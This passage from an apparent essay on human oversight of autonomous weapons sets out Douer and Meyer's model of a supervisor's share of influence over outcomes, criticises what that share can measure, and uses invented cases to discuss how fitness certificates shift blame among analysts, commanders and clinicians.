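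1. Strikes still happen in half of all cases, because the two kinds of departure cancel out (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5). The total uncertainty is therefore 1 bit.
2. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict the outcome with 95 per cent confidence. The remaining uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits.
3. The supervisor's share is 0.29 / 1, or about 29 per cent.

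The share is 0 if the supervisor never departs from the machine's advice, about 47 per cent if the supervisor departs from it in 10 per cent of cases, and 100 per cent if the outcome is unrelated to the advice.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a hypothetical weapon whose operator could overrule it. The operator's share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as good. The share could be the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it. They conclude that merely keeping a person in the loop does not give that person much influence.

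However, the model measures influence without showing whether the supervisor used any judgement. A supervisor who overruled the machine whenever a 20-sided die came up 1 would also depart from its advice 5 per cent of the time and score 29 per cent. A supervisor who carefully checked the machine's advice each time and always agreed would score 0, and so would one who did the exact opposite of every recommendation, because in both cases the machine's output would predict every outcome perfectly.

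The share is also an average over many decisions, so it is a poor guide to blame for any one of them. A night watchman may make no difference for years, but he is still to blame if he chooses to sleep through a burglary. Similarly, the drone supervisor might have a tiny share overall and still have been able to save the people in the car.

The model also does not yet account for fitness. In the weapon example, Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who understands the machine's abilities, and leave out stress, stamina and time pressure. Exhaustion could raise or lower the share. A tired supervisor who approved everything would score 0, but one who kept pressing the wrong button would score higher than a careful colleague who seldom needed to overrule the machine.

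The share is more useful as a warning about the job. If rested and trained supervisors have a share near zero while the weapon keeps making mistakes, they are not catching those mistakes. The army should also count how many of their overrides are correct, because random overrides would raise the share too.

### What a fitness certificate does to blame

Elish's account of autopilots shows how certification can shift blame onto the pilot. American regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. If the autopilot gives that much time but the handover itself confuses the pilot and the plane crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

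Elish is writing about certificates for machines. The arguments below extend her reasoning to certificates for people, using invented cases.

Suppose an analyst has passed a medical, slept well and completed the training. The unit's procedure is to compare two camera views before approving a target, and there is plenty of time to do so. The analyst skips the second view to leave early, and a family dies. The certificate makes this analyst easier to blame because it rules out some excuses, such as an unnoticed illness. But the case against the analyst rests mostly on skipping the check despite having time for it, and would be nearly as strong without a certificate.

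The certificate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because dangerous unfitness is probably rare even among people who have not been tested. It does not show that the person accepted the job freely, either. Matthias thinks that an operator who uses a machine as its manual directs has accepted responsibility for the results, but a soldier ordered to the console may have had no real choice.

Certification could shift blame from the supervisor to the commander in a different case. An air-defence officer falls asleep at the console twice in a week. A colleague reports it to the commander, who can suspend the officer and has a rested replacement, but leaves the roster unchanged to avoid paperwork. On the next night shift, the officer falls asleep again and fails to stop the weapon from firing on an airliner.

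The commander meets all three conditions of blame. Without a fitness scheme, the commander might say that watching for tired officers was nobody's job, but a scheme that assigns this duty to commanders would remove that excuse. The officer may also deserve blame, for instance for lying about sleeping well, but that would not reduce the commander's blame if the commander had reason to doubt the lie. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same death, so blame differs from Douer and Meyer's shares, which measure how much of the outcome each side determines.

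It is harder to decide whether to blame the clinician who certified the officer. If the clinician ignored a record of a serious sleep disorder, the clinician shares some of the blame. But even a careful clinician will miss some unfit people, so a certified supervisor's failure does not prove that the clinician was careless. If armies blamed clinicians for every such failure, clinicians would protect themselves by rejecting more people who are fit.

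A certificate could also protect the institution that issued it. Suppose an army expects each analyst to approve or reject 600 targets in an eight-hour shift, or one every 48 seconds, without ever testing whether anyone can do this reliably. After a mistaken strike, investigators find that the software passed its review and the analyst's certificate was valid, so they conclude that a fit, qualified person made an individual error. The analyst becomes a crumple zone, taking the blame for failing at a job that may have been impossible.

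An army could reduce the danger by writing the limits of the job into the certificate. For example, it might certify an analyst as fit to review at most 20 targets an hour, for no more than six hours at a time, after at least seven hours off duty. The army would have to base those numbers on tests with rested, healthy analysts, because guessed limits would give false reassurance. If a commander then demanded one decision every 48 seconds, investigators could use the certificate as evidence against the commander instead of the analyst.
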